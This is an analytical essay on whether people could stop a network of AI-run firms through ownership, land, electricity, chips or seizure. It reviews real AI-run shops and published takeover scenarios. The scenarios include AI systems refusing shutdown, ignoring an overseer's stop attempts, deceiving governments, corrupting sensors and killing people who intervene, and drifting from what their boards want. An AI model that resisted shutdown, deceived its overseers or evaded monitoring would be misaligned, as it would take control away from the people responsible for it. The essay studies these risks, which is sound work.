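# Could humans stop an economy of AI-run firms through ownership, land, power, chips and seizure?

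## What AI-run firms are, and what it would mean to stop them

Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI describe how people could lose control of the economy without a machine rebellion. Companies hand their management to AI systems because their competitors do. The companies come to trade mostly with one another, and over the years their output serves people less and less, until nobody can halt them. A common reply is that people could always stop such an economy, because they would still own the companies and the land under the data centers, supply the power and make the chips, and a government could send officers to seize the companies' property.

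The reply groups together powers that have little in common. A shareholder's right to vote and a utility's ability to cut off electricity belong to different people and work at very different speeds, and an argument against relying on one may not apply to the other. We therefore need to examine each power separately, using terms with fixed meanings.

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the management decisions and do most of the work, whoever owns it. For example, a freight broker's software might find the loads, set the prices and pay the truckers, while a retired couple holds all the shares and collects the dividends. The firm is still AI-run, and the reply depends on the couple continuing to own it.

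### How far such firms exist in late 2026

The best-documented attempts still fall short of that definition. Most come from Andon Labs, an AI safety startup that began with a vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts how the first AI shopkeeper, a version of the company's Claude model nicknamed Claudius, lost money and sold tungsten cubes below cost. By December 2025, newer models and better tools, such as an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, had largely ended the loss-making weeks, and the shop had spread to New York and London. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines, with total sales of only a little over $14,000. In April 2026 the startup expanded to a shop in San Francisco, managed by Luna, which runs on Claude, and a café in Stockholm, managed by Mona,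 which runs on Google's Gemini. Both lose money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found in September that Luna's starting $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

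Models did better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. A model first beat the human baseline on the original version in May 2025, according to technews (2026), *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of the startup's own account. Making a profit is harder with real rent and wages to pay, but Andon Labs expects both premises to turn a profit eventually. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, phone and banking.

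Humans still seem to have the last word in these businesses, although Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told the editorial director of *Fortune* that they have no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In August, the San Francisco shop dismissed an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. Luna eventually recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff, and its founders signed the lease. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a human checked every purchase. When Claudius mistook a vote on a name for an election and announced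 that a member of Anthropic's staff was now chief executive of the business, the people overseeing the project took back control.

One episode is weak evidence the other way. A journalist at *Fortune* asked another of the startup's agents, Vendo, to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and Lichtenberg reports that it refused. But the journalist was one of about 25 colleagues trying to trick the agent, one of them with a forged letter, and nothing suggests that any of them had authority to shut it down. An owner would want an agent to refuse shutdown requests from strangers. The episode doesn't show whether Vendo would also have refused a request from Andon Labs.

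Businesses this small are easy to stop. Andon Labs could end either one by cancelling a credit card and paying off the staff. The argument over switching off an economy is about firms many thousands of times larger. Petersson guesses that AI will be able to run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five, but his company offers the software, so he has a stake in that forecast.

### Why good managers might not be enough

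An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what the person it works for wants, even if it does the job badly. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of employees, along with canned tomatoes that appear in no dish on the menu. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at one time, because Mona lost track of old orders once they dropped out of it. If that explanation is right, Mona was trying to run a decent café and doing it badly. A purchasing agent that padded its orders to win favours from a supplier would lack intent alignment even if the café prospered.

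Intent alignment matters to the switch-off argument because an aligned manager would close the firm when the owner told it to. But it does not settle the argument, because every manager in an industry could faithfully serve its owner while the industry as a whole did something none of the owners wanted.

That possibility is the core of multipolar failure, a catastrophe that many competing AI systems, firms or states bring about with no single one in charge. For example, a hundred AI-run farming companies might drain the aquifer they share, though none of them intends to, because any company that pumps less loses its contracts to the others. In a multipolar failure, the same pattern spreads across the things people need to live. In a unipolar catastrophe, by contrast, one dominant system or power is responsible, so anyone who wants to stop it at least has a single target.

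*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, gives the best-known account of how this might happen. It describes what Critch calls the production web, a network of AI-run firms that trade mainly with one another and need no input from outside. A mining company might sell ore to a steelmaker, which sells beams to a robot builder, which sells diggers back to the mine, while a power company in the same network supplies them all with electricity. Critch credits the writer Scott Alexander with an earlier version, the "ascended economy". Nothing in 2026 resembles the production web; Mona, for example, buys bread from ordinary wholesalers and needs baristas to serve it.

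The web of AI-run firms is hard to stop because it doesn't need outside input. Human customers, suppliers and staff have leverage over a firm that depends on them, but a firm that deals only with other AI-run firms is free of most of that leverage. Its owners, its landlords and the state can still put pressure on it.

### Five levers

A lever is a means by which people could slow or stop AI-run firms. The switch-off argument relies on five:

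- **Ownership.** Shareholders and boards order the firm to change course or to close.
- **Land.** Landowners refuse to sell or lease sites, and public authorities refuse permits to build on them.
- **Electricity.** Utilities and grid operators cut the supply.
- **Chips.** Governments or manufacturers withhold the processors on which AI systems run.
- **Seizure.** Officers of the state enter the data centers and take them over or shut them down.

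Refusing land, permits and new chips stops growth, but existing data centers and the firms that depend on them keep running. Stopping those requires an owner's order, a power cut or seizure. A utility can block growth by declining to connect new sites, or stop existing sites by disconnecting them.

Levers on growth are gentler than levers on operation, because nobody loses a service they already have. But they do the most good early, when AI-run firms are small and useful and few people see a reason to hold them back. Anyone who waits until the danger is obvious will have to use a lever on operation, which by then may cut off things people depend on.

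### Five tests for a lever

An off switch does not by itself give anyone control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say this requires four things. First, someone must be able to set and change goals. Second, there must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Third, the system that acts needs enough capacity, including force, reach and reaction time, to deal with whatever gets in its way. Fourth, the goals of the system's parts must fit the overall goal well enough. A government whose police refuse to enforce a shutdown order meets the first condition, because it can set the goal, but fails the fourth, because the police don't share it.

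Five plainer questions cover most of the same ground for any one lever:

1. Who may order it?
2. Who carries it out?
3. How much does it stop?
4. How fast does it work?
5. What does it cost people?

In an ordinary case with no AI, an inspector visits a furniture factory and finds chained fire exits and drums of solvent next to the boiler. If the law lets the city's chief building official close the factory at once and keep it closed during any appeal, two inspectors can post the notice and lock the doors in an afternoon, with a few police officers present in case the owner objects. The factory pays none of them. The closure stops all the company's production because it has only one site and cannot move its saws overnight. Two hundred people lose several weeks' pay, which is a real harm, and furniture shops order their chairs from other suppliers.

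The lever passes on every question because of facts about the factory's surroundings that the city can take for granted. The law names an official. The people who enforce the order answer to the city and can do their work without the factory's help. The machines sit in one place. Most importantly, the factory is small compared with the economy around it, so the city can do without its chairs. AI-run firms could differ on each point. For example, a firm might rent computing capacity in four countries, or supply the software that the police use to plan their day.

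### One firm, one industry, the whole network

The city has succeeded if it wanted to protect the workers in that building, but it may have achieved nothing if it wanted less solvent in the region's air. The rival chair maker that picks up the orders may use the same solvent.

Critch builds his argument on this kind of replacement. He describes what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to run its course whichever participants carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The group still arrives even if different people take turns at the front. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch tells the story once with managers automated first and once with engineers automated first. The outcome is the same because any firm that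 holds back loses ground to firms that don't. He concludes that aligning or shutting down individual companies will not be enough to avert it.

For a single firm, this is hard to dispute. Critch offers stories and an analogy rather than data, but the step he needs is common in ordinary commerce. If a court closed one AI-run freight broker on Monday, its customers would be with other brokers by the end of the week. The argument is weaker against an order that binds every competitor at once. A national ban on AI management in freight would leave no domestic rival to take over the work. The pressure would then come from abroad, or from AI-run manufacturers that start moving their own goods, so the ban would have to keep widening to stay effective.

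Critch also draws a hopeful lesson from the restaurant example. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave, and he suspects that changing the structure of competition may likewise be easier than dealing with firms one by one. Alongside work on the AI systems themselves, he would make dealings between firms more cooperative and reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he says that what counts as tolerable still needs working out. The analogy looks strained here because friends can talk to one another and want roughly the same dinner, while firms under different owners and governments have no such conversation and each gains if the others slow down first.

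An order that reached the whole network would leave no AI-run rival to fill the gap. Closing the factory did little harm because people could turn to another supplier, but they would lose that option if the AI-run firms had been growing the food and running the water plants. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control over something they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without any AI gaining control of it, because disruption alone is enough. By that standard, a government that halted every AI-run firm and then could not feed its cities would also have lost control.

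## At what point the failure stories take the levers away

The best-known stories about an AI-run economy end with people unable to stop it, though in most of them people could have stopped it earlier. People lose the levers at quite different points in these stories, and only some of the stories explain why.

Not all of the writers meant their stories as forecasts. Scott Alexander, whose *Ascended Economy?* (2016) is the oldest of them, doesn't expect the future to look like that, because he thinks a superintelligent AI would more likely transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. Andrew Critch, in the discussion under his post on the production web, put the chance of this general kind of catastrophe at 10 percent or more this century. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduces *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) as a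 case in which, compared with what he expects, alignment is harder, society copes better, and the outcome is still worse. A gap in one of these stories therefore shows where the argument for worrying needs more support, but it doesn't refute a prediction.

### Firms that no government can reach

Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and another algorithm replaces the chief executive. Then a venture capital fund run by software buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials instead of family cars. He imagines the same thing happening everywhere, until algorithm-run banks are lending to algorithm-run companies that sell only to each other.

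Humans keep ownership in most of these stories. Alexander thinks humans should always be "the stockholders of last resort", because a human had to put money into the first company, and the chain of ownership ends with people however many funds stand in between. He isn't certain, and asks his readers whether this is right. He also doubts that companies would cut people out on purpose. A steelmaker and a maker of mining robots could in principle supply each other forever, but no investor would want to pay for such a loop, so it would have to form by accident. He worries more about long supply chains. If there are a hundred layers of companies between a mine and any human customer, and each company's goals differ slightly from those of the company it serves, the mine may end up working toward something no human wants.

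Alexander does remove one lever, regulation, at the start. He expects these companies to be nearly impossible to regulate because the existing tools for building them run on cryptocurrency and on cloud computing that crosses borders. If a government banned Uber, somebody could write a replacement app that took payment in bitcoin and offered a small cut of each fare to anyone who lent it processing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running, and Alexander concludes that the only way to destroy the company would be to arrest every driver and passenger.

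This argument is fairly good for a ride-sharing app, which needs so little computing that a few strangers' machines could run it. It works much less well for the battery maker, because authorities can find a battery factory and the data centers that run the strongest AI models of 2026. Alexander also overestimates how much enforcement a city would need. It could fine enough drivers that driving for the app no longer paid, without catching all of them. His story has no moment at which a halt becomes impossible, because the firms are out of reach from the start. That is believable only for firms that are almost entirely software.

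### When officials lose the trail

Critch tells the production web story several times, changing who does what. In version 1a, the web grows out of mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with robotic factories that can build almost anything. The list includes the businesses that hold building land and supply power, though Critch doesn't dwell on this. Within a few years, most of the companies in the web have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. A public regulator may still have authority over an AI-run utility at that point, but the engineer who would have carried out its order to cut the power has retired.

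Next the companies start making deals too fast for banks to handle, so they move to purely digital currencies. Regulators who used to follow the payments have nothing left to audit. Lawsuits fail too, because the companies sell people a wealth of goods very cheaply and American antitrust policy follows a "consumer welfare standard", under which the main test is whether consumers are worse off. The companies' boards are worried and overwhelmed, and they can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

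Nobody has lost any physical power yet. A government can still find a factory even if it can't read the factory's accounts. Its officials lack grounds for acting that would stand up in court, but a legislature could supply them by passing a law. Antitrust is an odd place to look for those grounds anyway, because a government wouldn't need it to prosecute a company that drained a town's drinking water.

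Critch describes the loss of physical control in a single sentence. People become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then the facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs". If the facilities are everywhere, an order that reaches some of them leaves the rest running. If they are well defended, officers can't get in. And if people's basic needs depend on them, a successful shutdown is itself a disaster. Critch partly explains how the facilities spread and how people came to rely on them, but not who built the defences or why governments that could still refuse a building permit allowed them. The web of companies then uses up farmland, water and finally oxygen, which people need and machines don't. Version 1b, in which the companies automate their engineers before their managers, ends the same way.

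### When stopping costs more than anyone will pay

In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, so payments can still be traced. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or fall behind. Later, some people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies and return to an economy centred on humans. The governments can't find a way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so they don't.

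This is the only one of Critch's versions in which anyone asks for a halt, and it has the best explanation of why none happens. Countries already compete for companies by offering low taxes and light regulation, and that competition would give each government a reason not to act early, when acting would be easier. People whose food came from the web would also understandably resist losing it. The claim that this would lead to civil war needs more support, because people who would starve in a sudden shutdown might accept one that took ten years and built other suppliers first, a possibility Critch doesn't consider.

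In Christiano's story the obstacle is a foreign rival. AI systems run factories, shipping and much of finance, and people judge them by results because they no longer understand the work. In some early scandals, an AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People respond with more audits, more cameras and heavier penalties in training, and these fixes work. But the economy keeps speeding up, and many people are frightened.

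At that stage, Christiano writes, people still understand enough to shut the whole thing down, or at least to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. But any country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this, so no country stops. The United States would need China to stop at the same time.

An agreement between the two governments would remove the obstacle in Christiano's story, but in Critch's version 1c it would leave millions of people wondering where to buy food. Christiano's governments do sign treaties against some of the worst things the machines might do, but he doesn't explain why they never agree to a halt. They do roughly that in a recent scenario Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US government realises in the late 2020s that it has no control over events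 while the race continues, and the plan rests on a joint regulatory regime with China.

Without such an agreement, people in Christiano's story lose their chance gradually, with no clear last day. Machines build and install the sensors that are supposed to detect trouble. When inspectors take a factory apart, they find robots whose purpose they can't work out. People train watchdog systems to look for danger, but the systems always find something frightening, so people stop listening. People can still stop any machine whose attempt to take power would be visible on camera.

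Christiano attributes the ending to a failure of outer alignment, which means that the AI systems learned what their training rewarded, but the training rewarded the wrong thing. It rewarded a world with no reports of trouble, and the systems eventually get that by taking over the reporting. They corrupt or destroy the sensors, fill the training data with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. They also seize the data centers, so the machines, rather than people, end up using seizure, the last lever on the list.

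Christiano's story centres on a world that goes from somewhat strange to completely transformed in about three years, though he guesses the change could take anywhere from 3 to 30 years. He thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

### When there is no time

Critch's version 1d takes months, while the others take years. A fictional company releases free bargaining software so that more people will trade in its new digital currency. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which are programs that make deals and earn money without a manager. There are five DAOs after one month and dozens after two. Some run anonymous news sites, where they leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost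 every major company. Before governments can coordinate a response, several DAOs have hired mining and construction companies to supply and build large, well-defended facilities. Work on them all starts within the first six months.

Land is the next lever humans lose. Between the sixth and twelfth months, a DAO that has done well on the stock market buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies. It builds free solar-powered houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the year, and robot farms to feed people. Many homeowners get free cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them to comply. Factories then start building more factories. Each one produces five more a day, so a single factory would become more than 250,000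 in a week if none ran short of materials.

Critch explains more fully in this version than in the others how humans lose the levers. An automated organisation buys the land, gifts win over the public, and drones threaten the people who could give orders. But for some months in the middle of the story, a government could still tell the contractors to stop work. The well-defended facilities are still under construction in month six, and human carpenters are still building the first houses months later. Critch argues that officials would respond more slowly and with less coordination than they would to a pandemic, because a pandemic looks harmful and the DAOs look beneficial. That may be right, but it is a claim about politics, and the facilities' defences play no part until later.

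### Two stories from 2025

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario Alexander co-wrote, did aim at predictive accuracy and drew on trend extrapolations and wargames. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, a superintelligent AI deceives the US government, which uses it to industrialise as fast as possible. The AI wants to be widely deployed, and people are already keen to deploy it. Its opponents lose credibility, and it gains so much influence over the government that a shutdown becomes very unlikely. Once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the government combines the leading AI projects, centralises their compute and brings in outside overseers.

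In the race ending, a single AI system deceives the government, so the story isn't about competing firms. It is still relevant because the state never loses the physical means to intervene. The slowdown ending shows what the state could have done with control over compute, but in the race ending the people who could give the order no longer want to.

*A history of the future, 2025-2040* (2025) comes closer to describing an economy of AI-run firms. By the late 2020s in this story, an investor can spend $100,000 a year on AI services and start a large number of autonomous companies. Most fail, but a few find tiny niches, such as one that gets caterers to bid for the lunch contracts of a dozen Brazilian schools. Closing any one company would achieve little, because a hundred others can copy its product. But they all need to buy or rent computing, and the biggest AI models stay inside a few laboratories.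 Robots are still clumsy in 2028, and American politicians are arguing over a law that would require a human in the loop for many corporate and government functions. Humans therefore still have the levers through the end of the decade, even though AI-run companies are everywhere.

### Which test fails first

The table applies the five tests to a halt in each story. The bold cell marks the test that fails first.

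| Story | Who may order it? | Who carries it out? | How much does it stop? | How fast does it work? | What does it cost people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ascended Economy?* | Governments, each within its own borders | Police | **Arresting the programmer leaves the firm running** | No deadline given | Little at first |
| Production web, 1a | **Regulators lose the trail and courts find no harm** | Officers, who later face defended sites | Facilities are everywhere by the end | Too late once people are certain | Basic needs depend on the web |
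| Production web, 1c | Governments, when citizens ask | Whoever would fight a civil war | Firms can favour laxer countries | No deadline given | **People need the firms to survive** |
| Production web, 1d | Governments, until drones visit their leaders | Officers, who later face defended sites | Factories spread across the Earth | **Work on defended sites starts within six months** | Free homes and food would stop |
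| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Rival governments, acting together | People at first, later forces they don't understand | Everything, for a time | In time, until machines seize the sensors | **A country that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant** |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | **A government under the AI's influence won't give the order** | No order to carry out | Compute, if the state chose to centralise it | Only before the AI has enough robots | No halt, so no cost |

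Some of these placements are debatable. In version 1c, competition between countries weakens regulation well before anyone asks for a shutdown, so the third test arguably fails first. I marked the point where a halt itself fails.

The second test is not the first to fail in any of the six stories. Several include physical defences, such as machines keeping police out of a data center, but these appear only after a halt has already become illegal, unaffordable, too slow or unwanted.

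### How much of the loss is argued

Critch openly leaves out how and when governments and banks fall behind in tracking and regulating the companies. He writes that the production web can become independent of people regardless of these details, as long as governments and banks eventually fall behind. He offers the different versions of the story as evidence that the outcome is robust, since it happens even when banks automate themselves.

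But the versions differ only in how they reach the same ending. Governments fail to keep up in all of them, so the versions can't show that governments would fail in practice. Someone who thinks regulators would cope could accept every detail about managers, engineers and banks and still reject the ending. Critch's general reason is competitive pressure, which supports part of his case. It explains why companies automate, why countries relax their rules and why people come to rely on the cheapest supplier. It also explains some of the defences in version 1d, where factory-building DAOs fortify their territory in case they later go to war with one another. Critch gives no reason for the defences in versions 1a and 1c.

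*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares takeover stories partly by how the takeover becomes irreversible. It places the point of no return earlier in the production web than in Christiano's story. The production web's companies pursue only output, so they can start using up water and air as soon as nobody can stop them. The systems in Christiano's story aim to make everything look good, so they have to wait until they can also fool the sensors. That ordering seems right, but it assumes that at some point nobody can stop the companies, which is the claim in dispute. There may also be no single point of no return if people lose their influence in many small steps, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues.

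### Would people wait that long?

One commenter on Critch's stories objected that the slow versions need people to stay foolish and badly coordinated for a long time, while a shutdown is still possible and there are good reasons for one. The commenter saw the response to covid, the lead-up to the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis as the nearest precedents, but thought none matched exactly. Carl Shulman added that the leading powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Christiano asked why firms meant to serve their shareholders would ruin them.

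Another reader, who admires the post, thought that almost all the scenarios assume very efficient markets. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can revolt. In *A history of the future*, for example, many banks and healthcare businesses adopt AI slowly because the paperwork takes a long time and they face little competition. The reader expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors. Slow adoption helps people use the levers, though, because it lengthens the period in which a halt would do little damage.

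In Critch's story, no single step is large enough to set off a response. Two rival cultures both have powerful AI and hope to preserve human values. Within one of them, a group emerges that cares more about efficient business. The change is so subtle that leaders never meet to regulate it, and each advantage the group gains is too small to alarm a regulator. The advantages add up until the leaders can no longer suppress the group and the rival culture has to copy it. The arithmetic supports this, since a group that grows 2 percent a year faster than its neighbours doubles its relative size in 35 years.

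Christiano thought the edge would be too small to matter in time. He estimated that someone who saved 95 percent of their income while everyone else saved 99 percent would lose about half their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss of about a third.

I find Critch's answer convincing for the early years, when acting would be easy but hardly anyone sees a reason to. It doesn't explain the later parts of his own stories. In version 1a the boards are worried before anyone mentions defences, and in version 1c citizens openly ask for a shutdown. Once people are asking for a shutdown, the small size of each step can't be what prevents it. The obstacle has to be dependence, which would have to be severe.

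*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) defends the long delay in a different way. Kendiukhov thinks most stories of takeover by artificial superintelligence (ASI) give the AI extraordinary abilities because they assume people will defend themselves fairly well. In Kendiukhov's view, real institutions may not. A government might order a laboratory to switch off its safety filters for the sake of industrial competitiveness. Some people might help a plainly dangerous AI because they found it exciting or profitable. Officials might play down early warnings, even deaths.

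Kendiukhov's evidence is a list of embarrassing accidents. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the reward signal during training and taught a model to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. At Meta, an AI agent began deleting the emails of a director of alignment and ignored her attempts to stop it, but she eventually stopped it by running to her computer and halting it by hand. These cases show that experts can be careless with AI systems, but they are poor evidence that a government would see a threat to its whole population and fail to use its levers. One reader of the post pointed out that AI research also depends on many things working, so a sufficiently incompetent world might wreck its chip factories before AI became powerful enough to wipe people out.

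## Give orders as the owner

Someone who wants to stop an AI-run firm would probably start with its owners, who can give it orders without a new law or the police. Humans also tend to keep this option in the failure stories. Alexander's firms have people at the end of the chain of ownership, and Critch's have boards of directors who can see that something is wrong. Either these owners could stop their firms and choose not to, or owning a firm gives people less power over it than they think.

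### What an owner can order

In work published in 1986 and 1990, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained that an asset's owner, unlike a business partner, has residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever contracts and law leave open about the asset's use. No contract covers every situation. A trucker's contract with a freight broker may fix the price per mile and the delivery time but leave out what happens if a bridge closes. The broker can hold the trucker to the contract, but the truck's owner decides everything else, including whether the truck runs next year. By this account, the right to switch a machine off belongs to its owner unless the owner has signed it away.

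Shareholders exercise these rights at one remove. The company owns the trucks, a board runs the company, and the shareholders choose the board. Suppose the retired couple who own an AI-run freight broker want it to stop. They would go through these steps:

1. **Vote.** They hold all the shares, so they can sign a written resolution at the kitchen table without calling a meeting.
2. **Replace the board.** If the directors resist, the couple remove them and appoint others, or appoint themselves.
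3. **Instruct or dismiss the management.** The new board orders the software to stop taking loads. If that fails, the board cancels the software's licence, changes the passwords and tells the bank to refuse its payments.
4. **Wind the company up.** The company stops trading, pays its creditors and sells what it owns, and the couple keep whatever is left.

The third step is harder in an AI-run firm than in an ordinary one. When a board dismisses a human chief executive, the accountant and the dispatcher stay and deal with the successor. Here one AI system may do all three jobs and hold every password. A manager with intent alignment would hand them over. With any other manager, the couple would depend on outsiders who recognise them as the owners, such as the bank, the cloud provider and in the end a court. (Whether AI systems themselves would respect title is a separate problem.)

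The fourth step may only move the company's assets to another AI-run firm. Liquidation sells them to the highest bidder, which in an economy of AI-run firms is likely to be one of those firms. The couple would then have closed their broker, but its trucks would soon be hauling the same loads for a rival.

Most large companies have no such couple. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership from control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). When thousands of people each own a small part of a company, none of them has much reason to study it or organise the others, so the managers run it with little interference. A person with a hundred shares who wants to close the company has to persuade the holders of most of the other shares. In Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, the board normally has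 to propose winding up before the shareholders can approve it. The process would take these shareholders months, whereas the couple could act in an afternoon.

Big funds have brought some of the scattered votes back together. An index fund owns part of nearly every listed company, so a few fund managers could in principle give the same order to a whole industry, leaving no listed competitor to pick up the work. But the order would cost their clients a lot of money, and private and foreign firms would carry on. A state could give such an order with less concern for returns. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government, would ideally be an easy way for citizens to act together as shareholders. Such a fund could also keep voting its shares if a company moved abroad, beyond the authority of the state's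 regulators.

### Is there always a human owner?

All of this requires a person who holds the shares. Alexander argues in *Ascended Economy?* that humans are the stockholders of last resort because people had to fund the first companies, which suggests that there will always be such a person.

Alexander allows for deliberate exceptions. A rich philanthropist might set up a self-running charity that supports mathematical research and answers to nobody. He doesn't worry much about this, because the charity would have only as much power as its share of the money, perhaps a thousandth of the total. His argument holds as long as such entities stay rare and don't grow faster than everyone else.

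Even when a chain of ownership ends in a person, profits pass along it much more easily than orders do. A teacher's pension fund might invest in a venture capital fund that owns part of a robotics company. If the company does well, some of the gain eventually reaches the teacher. But she can't vote the pension fund's stake, and the pension fund can't tell the venture capitalists which companies to close. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a similar example and says that middlemen take a cut at every link while the saver at the end has no control at all. A majority owner would have more control, but using it would be slow. If ten holding companies run by software stood between the owner and the firm, and each took a month to force to comply, the order would take ten months to arrive.

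A company might also have no owner. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), and his *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) explains how to do it. A founder creates a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners are called members and whose operating agreement sets its internal rules. As the only member, the founder adopts an agreement under which the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides, transfers the software and its hardware to the company, and then resigns. The company can still sign contracts, own a building and sue people, but no one is left to give it orders as its owner.

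The last step is disputed. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, replies that the operating agreement can change or remove this default. New York's statute gives 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Matt Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, objects that courts would never accept the result, even if the wording allows it, because it defeats the purpose of the statutes. Another critic, Lynn LoPucki, wrote that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

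Bayern's answer to Scherer is largely practical. Suppose a woman sells her house to an LLC that a robot runs. The LLC doesn't have to show her its operating agreement, so she has no occasion to object, and it's hard to see why a court should later give her back the house because the buyer offends her. If courts did insist on members, a founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then resign from both, leaving each as the other's only member. Or the company could have thousands of human members who can act only by unanimous vote, which in practice they would never reach. Bayern reads Scherer as accepting that nothing would obviously prevent such arrangements.

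Bayern has the stronger argument on whether people could set up such companies. A legislature could close the gap, as he concedes, but the obvious fix of requiring every company to have a human member would catch only the crudest version. The law would have to require a person with the power to stop the company. It would also have to apply widely, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that chartered it, so a single permissive state would keep the gap open.

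Idaho and Utah have barred their courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). These statutes may do little against Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the LLC and the software only decides what the LLC does.

A memberless company has no owner to give it orders, but regulators can still restrict what it does, and the authorities can ask a court to dissolve it, as with any LLC. It also needs a founder willing to give away a working business for good. Most founders aren't, but one would be enough if the business could grow.

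### Why would a firm stop serving its shareholders?

Suppose instead that the owners are human and their AI managers are intent-aligned. Christiano couldn't see how Critch's production web would get started in that case. In the discussion under Critch's post, he asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake when its shareholders wanted to benefit from it. He also asked at what point the aim of benefiting the shareholders would disappear if every machine in the company had it. A faithful chief executive that saw a disaster coming would explain it to the board. If food and oxygen ran short, faithful machines would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories.

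Critch answered by describing how the meetings stop. At first the automated chief executive checks in with its board regularly, and the board corrects it. But the check-ins slow the company down, and rivals that skip them pull ahead, so the directors tell the chief executive to check in less often. It may warn them that its decisions will fit their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as an obstacle, presumably because competitors who agreed to slow down together could be accused of running a cartel.

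Christiano considered this misalignment. In his view, central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent include a manager that keeps its directors content from day to day while drifting away from what they want, and one that returns the owners' property only if they check every day. Critch prefers to speak of degrees of alignment. He illustrated the danger of treating near-alignment as full alignment by pointing out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 remains 1. The example works only if nobody corrects the errors. If a board put things right after every thousand decisions, the figure would never fall below 0.90. Check-ins would therefore help a great deal, but the boards in Critch's scenario give them up.

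Another participant suspected that Christiano and Critch had different check-ins in mind. If a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, the system has drifted only slightly, but if it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, something was badly wrong with it. They guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become very laborious, whereas Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still be too much of a burden in a race.

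Christiano is right about the part that matters most for a shutdown. Nothing in Critch's account takes away a board's right to resume the meetings or close the company, and a faithful manager would obey either order immediately. The directors hold back because their company would lose business to its rivals. That may justify tolerating some drift, but it's a poor reason to carry on once they believe the business will kill them.

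If one board stopped alone, it might change nothing, because other firms would take its customers. An outside order binding every board would solve that problem. Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that a handful of leading powers have the legal authority and the force to impose one, and that faithful AI advisers would tell their leaders why they should.

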